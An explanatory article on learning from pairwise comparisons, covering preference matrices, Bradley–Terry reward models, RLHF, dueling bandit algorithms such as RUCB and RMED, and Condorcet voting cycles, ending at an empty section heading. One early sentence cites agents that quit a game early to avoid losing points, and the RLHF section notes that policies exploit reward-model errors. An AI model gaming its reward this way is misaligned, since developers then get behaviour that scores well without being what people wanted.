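# Learning from pairwise comparisons: cyclic preferences and voting paradoxes in reward learning

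## What does it mean to learn from pairwise comparisons?

Learning from pairwise comparisons is a branch of machine learning in which the feedback comes from an annotator who looks at two options and picks the better one. The learner receives no grade for either option. It has to use many such choices to find the best option, rank all the options, or learn to produce good new ones.

Two bodies of research depend on this kind of feedback. Dueling bandit algorithms, which date from 2009, repeatedly pick two options, observe which one wins, and try to find the best. Reward models convert people's choices between chatbot responses into numerical scores, and AI developers then train the chatbot to score highly. The standard methods in both fields started from the assumption that the comparisons reflect an underlying ranking. This assumption fails when a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to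 A, and "the best option" then has no obvious meaning.

### Why not ask for a number?

Yue, Broder and colleagues set out the dueling bandit problem in a 2009 paper, *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. Their motivating example is a company that installs a search engine for a new customer and must choose among several built-in ranking methods. They compare the quality of search results to the taste of food, because neither has a natural scale but people can reliably tell which of two options is better. The search engine can compare two ranking methods without asking users, by mixing their results into one list and counting the clicks on each method's links.

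In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) tracked searchers' eye movements and compared their clicks with manual relevance judgements. Clicks were informative but biased, so a click does not establish that a page is relevant. But the relative preferences the researchers derived from clicks were reasonably accurate on average.

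Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot reply to someone who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. But people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, so annotators read two replies and choose one. Agents can also exploit hand-written reward formulas. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases such as agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

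There is some direct evidence that comparing works better than rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants judged image captions both ways. They worked faster when comparing, and they agreed with one another more often, even after the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons to make the test fair. But the sample was small, and captions are short. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that even comparisons are hard for long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics, because an annotator who cannot follow the code, for example, may judge by style instead. For much the same reason, annotators can prefer a wrong answer that is stated confidently.

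Comparisons also carry less information than scores. If a judge scores each response against a checklist of weighted criteria, the scores show which response won, but a verdict alone does not show which criteria the loser missed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for scoring. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that some early projects used an eight-point scale running from one response to the other, then reduced the answers to a win or loss before training.

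### The preference matrix

The basic object is the preference matrix, a table whose entry p(i,j) is the probability that an annotator prefers option i to option j. For every pair of options, p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1, and p(i,i) is set to 1/2. If annotators can declare a tie, each option usually gets half a point.

The margin of i over j is p(i,j) − p(j,i). If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the margin of A over B is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the margin of B over A is −0.4. A margin near zero means that a learner needs many comparisons to tell which option is ahead. (Bandit papers usually work with p(i,j) − 1/2, which is half the margin. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, follow that convention.)

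An entry of 0.7 can mean that 70% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or that everyone finds the choice difficult and picks A seven times out of ten. The matrix is the same in both cases, even though the first involves a real conflict between people and the second only noise. Halpern and colleagues define the entries over a randomly drawn annotator, which allows for conflict, and they observe that standard reward learning treats all disagreement as noise around a shared truth.

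When the annotator is a language model, even the rule that the probabilities for the two directions sum to one may not hold, because the verdict can depend on which response comes first in the prompt. *Open Rubric System* (2026), a method for judging responses against explicit criteria, therefore runs every comparison in both orders. It accepts a preference only if the two verdicts agree, and otherwise records a tie.

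### From Bradley–Terry down to no assumption

Ten options make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. To avoid estimating every entry separately, researchers assume that the matrix has some structure.

The strongest common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score s, and the probability that i beats j depends only on the gap between their scores:

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j))))

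A score gap of 0 gives the higher-scored option a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so nine numbers determine the probabilities for all 45 pairs among ten options. Nine are enough because odds must multiply along a chain. If A beats B at two to one and B beats C at two to one, then A must beat C at four to one, or 80% of the time.

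Strong stochastic transitivity requires only that, when A is preferred to B at least half the time and B to C at least half the time, p(A,C) is at least as large as both p(A,B) and p(B,C). It doesn't require the odds to multiply. Every Bradley–Terry matrix satisfies this condition, because the product of two odds that are each at least one is never smaller than either of them.

A total order requires even less. The majority preferences must form a single ranking, say A over B over C, but A may beat C by a smaller margin than it beats B. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also describe a relaxed form of stochastic transitivity, in which A's margin over C may be smaller than the larger of the other two margins (A over B and B over C) by up to a fixed factor. With finitely many options and no ties, any total order satisfies this condition if the factor is large enough, so the factor mainly measures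 how far the preferences are from satisfying strong stochastic transitivity.

An even weaker assumption is that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others by majority. The majority preferences among the other options can form any pattern, including a cycle. The next weaker approach is to make no assumption at all.

| Assumption | A matrix that satisfies it | Why the assumption above it fails |
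|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | p(A,B) = 2/3, p(B,C) = 2/3, p(A,C) = 4/5 | (none above) |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | p(A,B) = 0.7, p(B,C) = 0.7, p(A,C) = 0.7 | Multiplying the odds would make p(A,C) about 0.84 |
| Total order | p(A,B) = 0.7, p(B,C) = 0.7, p(A,C) = 0.6 | p(A,C) is below 0.7 |
| Condorcet winner | A beats B, C and D with 0.6 each; p(B,C) = p(C,D) = p(D,B) = 0.7 | B, C and D form a cycle, so no ranking fits |
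| None | p(A,B) = p(B,C) = p(C,A) = 0.7 | Every option loses to another |

Each assumption implies the next one down, provided that no pair of different options has a probability of exactly 1/2. The fourth matrix needs a fourth option because, with only three options and no ties, a Condorcet winner leaves only one other pair to compare, so the options can always be ranked.

To fit Bradley–Terry scores to data, one looks for the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. That amounts to minimising the logistic loss, which for a single comparison is

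loss = log(1 + e^(s(loser) − s(winner)))

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the winner's score is higher by 1, and rises to 1.31 if the winner's score is lower by 1. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. The procedure doesn't check whether the model is true, so it will also fit scores to comparisons drawn from the last matrix in the table, although no scores can reproduce those probabilities.

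### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this loss to language models. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, then proceed in three steps.

1. They collect comparisons. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and annotators say which they prefer.
2. They fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small final layer that outputs one number, r(x,y), for a prompt x and a response y.
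3. They train the policy, meaning the language model's distribution over responses, by reinforcement learning. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step comes with a brake. The quantity to be maximised is

average of r(x,y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began. (Some papers write 1/β for the same weight.) The brake is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the proxy's errors. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the recipe standard, Lambert gives the scale as 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000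 for the reinforcement learning.

The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Errors that look minor in the reward model can therefore become large in the chatbot, as Halpern and colleagues stress.

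Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, rearranges that solution to show that a response's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant for each prompt. Developers can substitute this expression for the score in the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons without first fitting a reward model, but the method still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

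### Who picks the next pair?

A dueling bandit algorithm chooses which two options to compare next, so it can drop options that are clearly losing and focus on the close contests. But every comparison shows two options to a real user, so when a search engine tests a bad ranking method, it shows that user bad results.

A reward model usually learns from an existing dataset, so the pairs can't be chosen during training. They depend on which responses the sampled models happened to generate. The number of possible responses to a prompt is practically unlimited, so most pairs are never compared, leaving most entries of the preference matrix without data. The reward model has to fill them in by generalising from the responses that people did compare.

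Practice often falls between these two cases. Lambert describes contracts for vendors to deliver human comparisons in weekly batches, and reports that Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Developers want each batch to cover responses from a recent version of their own model, so earlier training influences what annotators see next, though no algorithm picks the individual pairs. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* sketches a full bandit version for chatbots. For each prompt, the system drafts several responses, chooses which two to show based on what it is still unsure about, and updates its estimates after the user's choice.

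### Where developers use comparisons in 2026

For a growing class of tasks, developers can use a program instead of human preferences to check whether a mathematical answer is right, whether code passes its tests, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the result as the reward. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert writes that most of the innovation in post-training is in this area, while preference methods shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Many recipes use both. DeepSeek trained its R1 model at length on checkable reasoning problems, then finished with a stage that mixed those problems with general prompts scored by preference-based reward models.

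Reward models remain the norm where no check exists. According to *Open Rubric System*, which offers an alternative, most reinforcement learning for general-purpose language models relies on a single learned score. *RRC* (2026), a study of open-ended tasks, trained its reward models on 40,500 labelled comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public dataset from NVIDIA. New human labels are expensive, and many teams do without them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented chatbot recipe, took every reward in its RLHF stage from a reward model that another group had released. It also trained on the prompts from a well-known human preference dataset, but did not use the preference labels.

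Comparisons are still used in fields where answers can be checked. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains generative reward models, which are language models that write their judgements as text, on 74,000 preference pairs in mathematics, code and safety. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses a generative reward model trained on human preferences to teach AI agents what personal information to withhold. The model compares every pair within a group of the agent's responses. Such a model can judge each pair separately instead of scoring each response, and this format allows it to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

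## How does a dueling bandit algorithm find an option that beats all the others?

A dueling bandit algorithm has to find the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others by majority, without showing users too many poor options. All the algorithms below assume that this winner exists. The early ones also assume that preferences among the other options follow a consistent order.

### The problem and two kinds of regret

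In the K-armed dueling bandit problem, as Yue and colleagues define it, an algorithm compares K options over T steps. At each step it picks two options, possibly the same one twice, and observes which wins. Bandit papers call this comparison a duel. The probability p(i,j) that option i beats option j stays fixed, and each outcome is independent of the earlier ones.

Comparing an option with itself gives the algorithm no new information, but it is how the algorithm uses what it has already learned. For example, when a search engine mixes a ranking method's results with results from the same method, users see only that method's results.

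Regret puts a price on each duel. Call the winner w, and let the gap of option j be p(w,j) − 1/2, which is half of w's margin over j. The strong regret of a duel is the average of the two options' gaps, so it is zero only when w meets itself. The weak regret is the smaller of the two gaps, so it is zero whenever w takes part. If w beats B 60% of the time and C 80% of the time, a duel between B and C has strong regret 0.2 and weak regret 0.1. A duel between w and C has strong regret 0.15 and no weak regret. (Yue and colleagues originally added the two gaps in strong regret instead of averaging them. Some later papers simply charge 1 for every duel that isn't free.)

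The right measure depends on the product. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, give the example of a food delivery app that recommends restaurants. Weak regret fits there because a customer who sees her favourite loses nothing when another restaurant appears beside it. In search, each result from a worse method takes the place of a better one, so strong regret fits.

### Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean

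The simplest plan is to compare every pair until the result is clear, then use the winner for the remaining steps. With 64 options there are 2,016 pairs, and only 63 of them include the winner, so most of the comparisons would be between the other options.

Yue and colleagues' Interleaved Filter algorithm avoids this by keeping one candidate and comparing it with each remaining option in turn. It drops any option that the candidate beats with high confidence. When an option beats the candidate with high confidence, that option becomes the new candidate. The better of the algorithm's two versions also drops every option that was trailing the old candidate at that moment, even if the evidence was still weak.

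Dropping options on weak evidence is safe only under strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if the new candidate beats the old one and the old one beats a third option, the new candidate beats the third option by at least the larger of those two margins. Interleaved Filter also requires a total order and the stochastic triangle inequality. Under this inequality, if A beats B and B beats C, A's lead over C is at most A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, where a lead is the probability of winning minus 1/2. Under these assumptions, the candidate changes about log K times, and the expected regret is of order K log T divided by the gap of the second-best option.

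Real preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity without containing any cycle. Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, compared six retrieval functions on a search engine for scientific papers. The best function, A, beat B, and B beat D with probability 0.56, but A beat D with probability only 0.54. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat D with probability at least 0.56.

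Beat the Mean, their algorithm, needs only the relaxed form of stochastic transitivity, with γ as the permitted factor. For any options j and k with j ranked above k,

γ × (p(w,k) − 1/2) ≥ the larger of p(w,j) − 1/2 and p(j,k) − 1/2

Strong stochastic transitivity is the case where γ = 1, but the six retrieval functions need γ = 0.06 / 0.04 = 1.5. The algorithm still requires a total order and the triangle inequality.

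At each step, Beat the Mean takes the option with the fewest recorded duels and compares it with a random remaining option. Each option's score is therefore its average win rate against the remaining options. When the lowest score is clearly below the highest, the algorithm removes the lowest-scoring option and deletes the other options' duels against it, so that the scores again cover only the remaining options.

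In simulations with up to 500 options, the regret of Beat the Mean grew in proportion to K. The regret of Interleaved Filter grew faster than that once γ reached about 1.3, because it could go through a long series of candidates, each only slightly better than the last. But the guarantee for Beat the Mean contains a factor of γ to the seventh power, and the user must supply γ in advance. A value that is too low can lead the algorithm to choose the option with the best average (the Borda winner) instead of the Condorcet winner, while a value that is too high makes it use more comparisons than it needs.

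### RUCB, line by line

Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), from Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues' 2014 paper *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, so it needs neither γ nor a total order. It also doesn't need to know the number of comparisons, T, which Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean use to set their confidence levels. This is useful because T is hard to guess in advance. If the guess is too high, the algorithm explores for too long, and if it is too low, the algorithm has to start again.

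RUCB has one setting, α, which controls how cautious it is. At each step t it does the following.

1. **Read the win counts.** A table records w(i,j), the number of times i has beaten j. Every entry starts at zero.
2. **Compute optimistic estimates.** For each pair, n is the number of duels so far, and

   u(i,j) = w(i,j)/n + √(α ln t / n)

The first term is i's observed win rate against j. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the pair is compared more often and grows slowly with time. A pair that has never been compared gets u = 2, and u(i,i) is always 1/2.
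3. **Choose a champion, c.** The pool of possible champions contains every option whose optimistic estimate is at least 1/2 against all the others. If only one option is in the pool, it becomes the champion, and RUCB also marks it as the presumed best. If there are several, RUCB picks the presumed best with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks at random among the rest. An option loses its mark as soon as it drops out of the pool. If the pool is empty, which can happen especially when preferences are cyclic and no option belongs in it, RUCB picks a champion at random.
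4. **Choose a challenger, d.** This is the option with the highest u(d,c), the one that could beat the champion by the most.
5. **Run the duel and update.** RUCB compares c with d and adds one to w(c,d) or w(d,c).

The bonus makes it easier for an option to become champion in step 3, but it also raises the other options' estimates against the champion in step 4. Since u(c,c) is 1/2, RUCB compares the champion with itself only when no other option has an optimistic estimate above 1/2 against it, and until then it keeps testing the champion against other options.

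Suppose α = 0.51 and A has won 60 of its 100 duels with B by step 1,000. The bonus is √(0.51 × 6.91 / 100), or about 0.19, so the interval for p(A,B) runs from about 0.41 to 0.79. The contest is undecided because the interval contains 1/2. If A has won 600 of 1,000 duels by step 10,000, the bonus has fallen to about 0.07 and the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.67. B's optimistic estimate against A is now 0.47, which is below 1/2, so B leaves the pool.

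Suppose that by step 1,000 in the same example, A has also won 70 of 100 duels with C, B has won 55 of 100 with C, and both A and B have clearly beaten every other option. C's optimistic estimate against A is 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.49, which is below 0.5, so RUCB excludes C and the pool contains only A and B. If A is champion, the strongest challenger is B, at 0.59. If B is champion, the strongest challenger is A, at 0.79. Either way, the next duel is A against B, the only one that could still change which option looks best.

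### Why regret grows as K log T

If B wins 40% of its duels with A, it remains a possible challenger until its bonus falls below 0.1. At step t, that takes 0.51 × ln t / 0.1² = 51 ln t duels, which is about 470 at step 10,000, 705 at step 1 million, and 940 at step 100 million. Each hundredfold increase in steps adds only about 235 duels.

RUCB never stops checking, because B might be the winner after an unlucky start. An algorithm that made a final choice at a fixed confidence level would sometimes pick the wrong option and use it at every remaining step. To keep the expected loss from this small over T steps, the chance of a wrong choice has to be about 1/T. That chance falls exponentially with the number of duels, so the number needed grows with log T.

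A loser with gap Δ therefore needs on the order of log T / Δ² duels with the winner. Each duel adds Δ/2 to the strong regret, so the total for that loser is roughly log T / Δ. Summing over the K − 1 losers gives regret of order K log T when the gaps are fixed.

This calculation counts only duels that include the winner. There are about K²/2 pairs, and if each needed log T duels, regret would grow as K² log T. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) reports that the first version of RUCB, from 2013, had a bound of that kind. Zoghi and colleagues then added the rule that gives the presumed best option a probability of 1/2.

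Under that rule, the winner faces itself only when every other option's optimistic estimate against it is below 1/2, so it then becomes the presumed best. It keeps that status if the confidence intervals are correct. From then on, whenever a contest with the winner is still open, RUCB has at least an even chance of choosing the winner as champion and continuing such a contest. Duels between two losers delay this by only about one step on average, so their number is at most proportional to the number of duels that include the winner, which come from only K − 1 pairs.

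The theorem provides a much weaker guarantee for α = 0.51, the setting that Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments. It guarantees that all the intervals are correct only after a number of steps that depends heavily on α. For 16 options and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives 7,680 steps when α = 1 and more than 10^250 steps when α = 0.51. The bound on expected regret requires α to be above 1, so the support for using 0.51 comes from how well it works in practice.

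### RUCB on search rankers

Zoghi and colleagues tested RUCB on choosing a search ranking method. They built 64 rankers from LETOR NP2004, a standard dataset of queries and documents with human relevance labels. Each ranker sorts documents by a single feature, such as PageRank. They mixed the results of each pair of rankers 4,000 times and simulated the clicks with a model of user behaviour. From these clicks they estimated a preference matrix, which they used to draw the outcomes of all later duels.

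They ran RUCB, Beat the Mean and Condorcet SAVAGE on sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers, with 100 runs of up to 4.5 million steps for each set. Condorcet SAVAGE is an earlier algorithm that also assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, but its regret bound grows as K² log T. Condorcet SAVAGE and Beat the Mean need to know the horizon T in advance, so the researchers ran them separately for each of several horizons between 1,000 and 4.5 million steps.

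By the end, RUCB's average regret was less than half that of Condorcet SAVAGE on all three sets. RUCB's worst run had considerably less regret than Condorcet SAVAGE's best run. RUCB also reached 80% accuracy in identifying the best ranker almost twice as fast. Beat the Mean's regret was still growing linearly after 4.5 million steps.

The relaxation parameters help to explain why the guarantee for Beat the Mean was of little use here:

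| Rankers | γ required | γ to the seventh power |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.85 | about 63,000 |
| 32 | 11.6 | about 28 million |
| 64 | 47.3 | about 530 billion |

Yue and Joachims had expected γ to be close to 1 in practice, as it was for their six retrieval functions. With more retrieval functions, there is more likely to be one that the winner beats only narrowly but another function beats easily, and one such case is enough to make γ large.

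These experiments fairly test how efficiently each algorithm uses its comparisons, but they are less informative about live search because the clicks were simulated and the preferences never changed.

### The lower bound and RMED

Yue and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can achieve regret that grows more slowly than K log T. They considered K versions of the problem, each with a different best option, in which the better option of any pair wins with probability 1/2 + ε. The version where option 1 is best and the version where option j is best differ only in the duels that include j. An algorithm that rarely tries j behaves similarly in both, so it has regret at nearly every step when j is best. To do well in both, it must run about log T / ε² duels with j. The same applies to every option other than the best, so total regret is at least of order K log T / ε.

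Komiyama and colleagues worked out the exact constant. To rule out option i, an algorithm must show that some other option beats it, and that option need not be the winner. Ruling out i by comparing it with j takes at least

log T / d(p(i,j), 1/2)

duels, where d(p, 1/2) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) measures how easy it is to distinguish a coin with bias p from a fair one. Each duel has strong regret equal to the average of the gaps of i and j. The lower bound takes the cheapest opponent for each loser and adds up the costs.

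In one of their examples, the winner beats B, C and D with probability 0.6 each, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B with probability 0.9 each. With T at 1 million, ruling out B by comparing it with the winner takes about 690 duels and adds about 34 to the regret. Comparing B with D instead takes about 38 duels. Each of those duels adds twice as much regret because neither option is the winner, but the total is under 4. The cycle among the losers makes the winner easier to find because each loser has an opponent that beats it more often than the winner does.

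Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), the algorithm that Komiyama and colleagues built from this analysis, keeps a running total of the evidence against each option. For every opponent that currently leads option i, it multiplies the number of duels between them by d at the observed win rate, then adds up the results to get I(i). The quantity e^(−I(i)) acts as the likelihood that i is the Condorcet winner. RMED keeps testing i while I(i) is within about log t of the lowest total, so it sets i aside once i is roughly t times less likely to be the winner than the current favourite.

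The basic version, RMED1, usually compares i with the favourite. Its regret matches the lower bound, including the constant, whenever the winner is the opponent that rules out each loser with the least regret. Komiyama and colleagues argue that this is common, because Condorcet winners tend to win by large margins. A test with 16 search rankers had exceptions, but using the winner instead of the least-regret opponent added less than 1.2% to the regret on average. For cases like the cycle above, RMED2 estimates which opponent would rule out i with the least regret and uses that one.

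RUCB's regret has the same order as the lower bound, but its proven bound has a larger constant. If the winner beats every other option 60% of the time and is also the opponent that rules out each of them with the least regret, RUCB's proven bound with α = 0.51 grows about 20 times as fast as the lower bound. RUCB's actual regret can be far below its proven bound.

### Double Thompson Sampling and Winner Stays

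Double Thompson Sampling, which Huasen Wu and Xin Liu introduced in 2016, replaces most of RUCB's optimistic estimates with random draws. For each pair, it keeps a probability distribution over p(i,j), based on the duels so far. It draws a value from each distribution and picks the option that beats the most others according to those values. It then draws new values and picks the opponent with the best chance against that option. Like RUCB, it uses confidence intervals to limit which options are eligible.

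If A has won 60 of 100 duels with B, a random sample from the distribution over A's win rate puts B ahead about 2% of the time, assuming the distribution started uniform. B therefore gets further chances roughly in proportion to how likely it still is to be better. With an optimistic estimate, B would remain a full contender until the estimate crossed a threshold. For a simplified version of the algorithm, Wu and Liu proved a regret bound of order K log T + K² log log T when a Condorcet winner exists.

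Chen and Frazier designed the main version of Winner Stays for a different objective, weak regret. Under weak regret, an algorithm can keep learning without adding regret as long as one of the two options it compares is the one that beats all the others. Winner Stays scores each option by its wins minus its losses and always compares the two highest scorers, breaking ties in favour of options from the previous duel.

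The first duel leaves one option on +1 and the other on −1. The leader then duels a new option, which has a score of 0, until one of them reaches +2 and the other −1. The winner meets the next option, and so on until every option has played. Then a new round begins, with the last round's winner as the leader.

The incumbent becomes harder to unseat as its score grows. With ten options, a challenger at the start of the second round has to win 11 more duels than it loses, while the incumbent needs only one more win than losses. If the challenger wins 40% of the time, it has about a 0.4% chance of unseating the incumbent. At the start of the third round, the chance is below 0.01%. Because these chances shrink so fast, the expected total weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long the algorithm runs. For K options, the limit is of order K² if there is a Condorcet winner and K log K if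 there is also a total order.

To limit strong regret, Chen and Frazier alternate these rounds with stretches in which the latest round's winner is compared only with itself. Each stretch is longer than the last by a constant factor, which they set to 1.1 in their experiments. Strong regret then grows as K² + K log T.

In a simulation with 50 options, where the better option always won 80% of the time, Winner Stays found the best one after about 500 duels. RUCB's weak regret was still growing almost linearly at the end of the run. The strong-regret version of Winner Stays outperformed seven other algorithms, including RUCB and RMED, on a 16-option dataset of sushi preferences and a 5-option dataset of search rankers. However, the theoretical guarantees for Winner Stays weaken quickly as any two options approach a tie, even if neither is the best option. Chen and Frazier acknowledge that RUCB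 and RMED have better bounds in this respect.

### Tree-guided identification and other results from 2026

Later work has reduced the dependence on K. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, report that El Mehdi Saad and three co-authors brought weak regret down to order K in 2024. In 2025 Lanjihong Ma and colleagues combined low weak regret with a reliable final answer, but their method assumed a total order and its bound had a factor of K log K. Wang and Ding's own method uses one shared procedure to limit weak regret, limit strong regret and identify the winner, and it allows cycles among the losing options. For fixed gaps, weak regret is of order K, strong regret is of order K log T, and identifying the winner takes on the order of K comparisons.

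The procedure places the options on a fixed binary tree and starts from any one of them. With eight options, the starting option first plays its neighbour. The survivor plays the winner of a knockout between the next two options, and the survivor of that match plays the winner of a knockout among the remaining four. Each match continues until the result is statistically clear. The procedure takes seven matches in all, like any knockout among eight options.

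The procedure finds the Condorcet winner as long as the matches that include it come out right, because the Condorcet winner beats whichever option emerges from the rest of the tree. Cycles among the other options therefore don't affect the result, and the procedure needs no transitivity assumption. To keep the total number of duels proportional to K, it allots a larger share of the permitted error to the large blocks, where most of the matches are, and requires more certainty in the later rounds of each knockout, where few matches remain.

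The algorithm's next step depends on the objective. If the goal is to identify the winner, it stops. To minimize strong regret, it compares the chosen option with itself for the remaining steps. To minimize weak regret, it keeps the chosen option in one position, tests all the others against it, and runs a new knockout if any of them seems to win. It repeats this with increasingly strict tests, so the expected weak regret stays finite.

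Wang and Ding tested the method on simulated problems with cycles among the losers. With 256 options and 100,000 steps, the version that was given the number of steps in advance had lower strong regret than all the existing algorithms in the comparison. The version that wasn't given this number did worse than Winner Stays, partly because it discards its data and identifies the winner again in each phase. The tree procedure also used 10% to 20% more duels to identify the winner than a plain knockout among all the options.

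The main drawback is that the algorithm can use a huge number of duels to decide between two losers that are nearly tied and meet early in the tree. When Wang and Ding held the winner's gap at 0.30 and repeatedly halved the smallest gap between losers, the number of duels grew by a factor of about 4.6 each time. A user who knows a lower limit on the winner's gap can avoid this by capping the length of each match. How to learn such a limit during the run is an open problem.

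The opposite difficulty arises when the winner is nearly tied with another option. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) studies how many duels it takes to identify the winner at a chosen confidence level. Comparing the winner directly with option i takes on the order of 1/Δ² duels, where Δ is i's gap, the winner's probability of beating i minus 1/2. If the winner beats i only 51% of the time, this comparison takes about 10,000 duels. But if another option beats i 90% of the time, about 6 duels against that option are enough to rule i out, ignoring constants and logarithms.

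This is the same shortcut as in Komiyama and colleagues' cyclic example, but their lower bound describes very long runs, in which the duels needed to find the right opponent become a negligible share of the total. Saad and colleagues count those duels. If 10 of 100 options beat i decisively, an algorithm must try about ten opponents before it finds one, so the search takes roughly 60 duels, still far fewer than 10,000. If only one of 100 does, the search takes about 600. An algorithm can search longer for a very strong opponent or accept a weaker one that takes more duels to confirm, and the best balance depends on the whole preference matrix.

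Their algorithm finds this balance without knowing the matrix. In each round, it scores every remaining candidate on its result against the strongest opponent found so far and on some of its worst results against the other candidates. It then removes the lowest-scoring eighth. The Condorcet winner has no truly bad results, so it tends to survive even when one of its contests is almost a tie. Saad and colleagues prove lower bounds that match the algorithm's performance up to logarithmic factors.

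## Why can sensible judgements form a cycle?

RUCB, RMED and Winner Stays search for a Condorcet winner, which doesn't always exist. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent, because a different group of annotators can make up the majority on each pair. A single annotator can also produce a cycle, and so can comparisons in which nobody disagrees.

### Five annotators, three rankings

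Suppose five annotators compare three responses to the same prompt.

- Two annotators rank them A, B, C.
- One annotator ranks them B, C, A.
- Two annotators rank them C, A, B.

A beats B by 4 to 1, since only the annotator who ranks B first disagrees. B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 3 to 2. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences go round in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The preference matrix for the five annotators, read row against column, is:

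| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The margins around the cycle are 0.6 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the same three rankings but lets the share of the population holding each one vary. The cycle appears whenever every share is below one half, so the shares don't have to be nearly equal.

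A knockout doesn't settle the matter, because whichever option sits out the opening match wins the final. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons can therefore choose the winner, as Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*

### McGarvey's theorem

In 1953 McGarvey proved that a group of annotators, each with a consistent ranking, can produce any pattern of majority wins and ties. His construction adds two annotators for each win. For A to beat B among four options, one ranks them A, B, C, D and the other ranks them D, C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their other votes cancel. Repeating this for each win builds the whole pattern.

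Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) note in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting with a Constant Number of Voters* that this takes at most n(n − 1) annotators for n options. For ten options that is 90 annotators, and every win is by 46 votes to 44. The theorem therefore covers which option wins each comparison, but not the margin.

Later constructions need far fewer annotators, on the order of n / log n. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports that three annotators can produce every tie-free pattern among seven options, but not every pattern among eight. It shows that five annotators can produce every such pattern among 12 options, but not among 22.

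### How strong can a cycle be?

Although rankings allow any pattern of wins, they limit the probabilities. Take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". A ranking must agree with at least one of them and at most two, because agreeing with all three or with none would make the ranking itself a cycle. Averaging over all annotators gives

1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

The five annotators reach the upper limit exactly, since 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2. If all three probabilities are equal, none can exceed 2/3. A three-option cycle in which each option beats the next 70% of the time would add up to 2.1, so no population of consistent annotators can produce it. Longer cycles allow larger majorities. With twelve options, each can beat the next with a majority of 11 in 12.

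The same limits also rule out some matrices that contain no cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then C can beat A at most 20% of the time. If A beats C only 70% of the time, the majority ranking is still A, B, C, but no mixture of consistent rankings can generate the matrix. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, use this example to distinguish whether majority preferences form a cycle from whether the individual judgements behind them are inconsistent. Satisfying these limits (the triangle inequalities) for every three options guarantees that some mixture of rankings fits the matrix when there are up to five options, but not when there are six or more.

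### Cycles within one person

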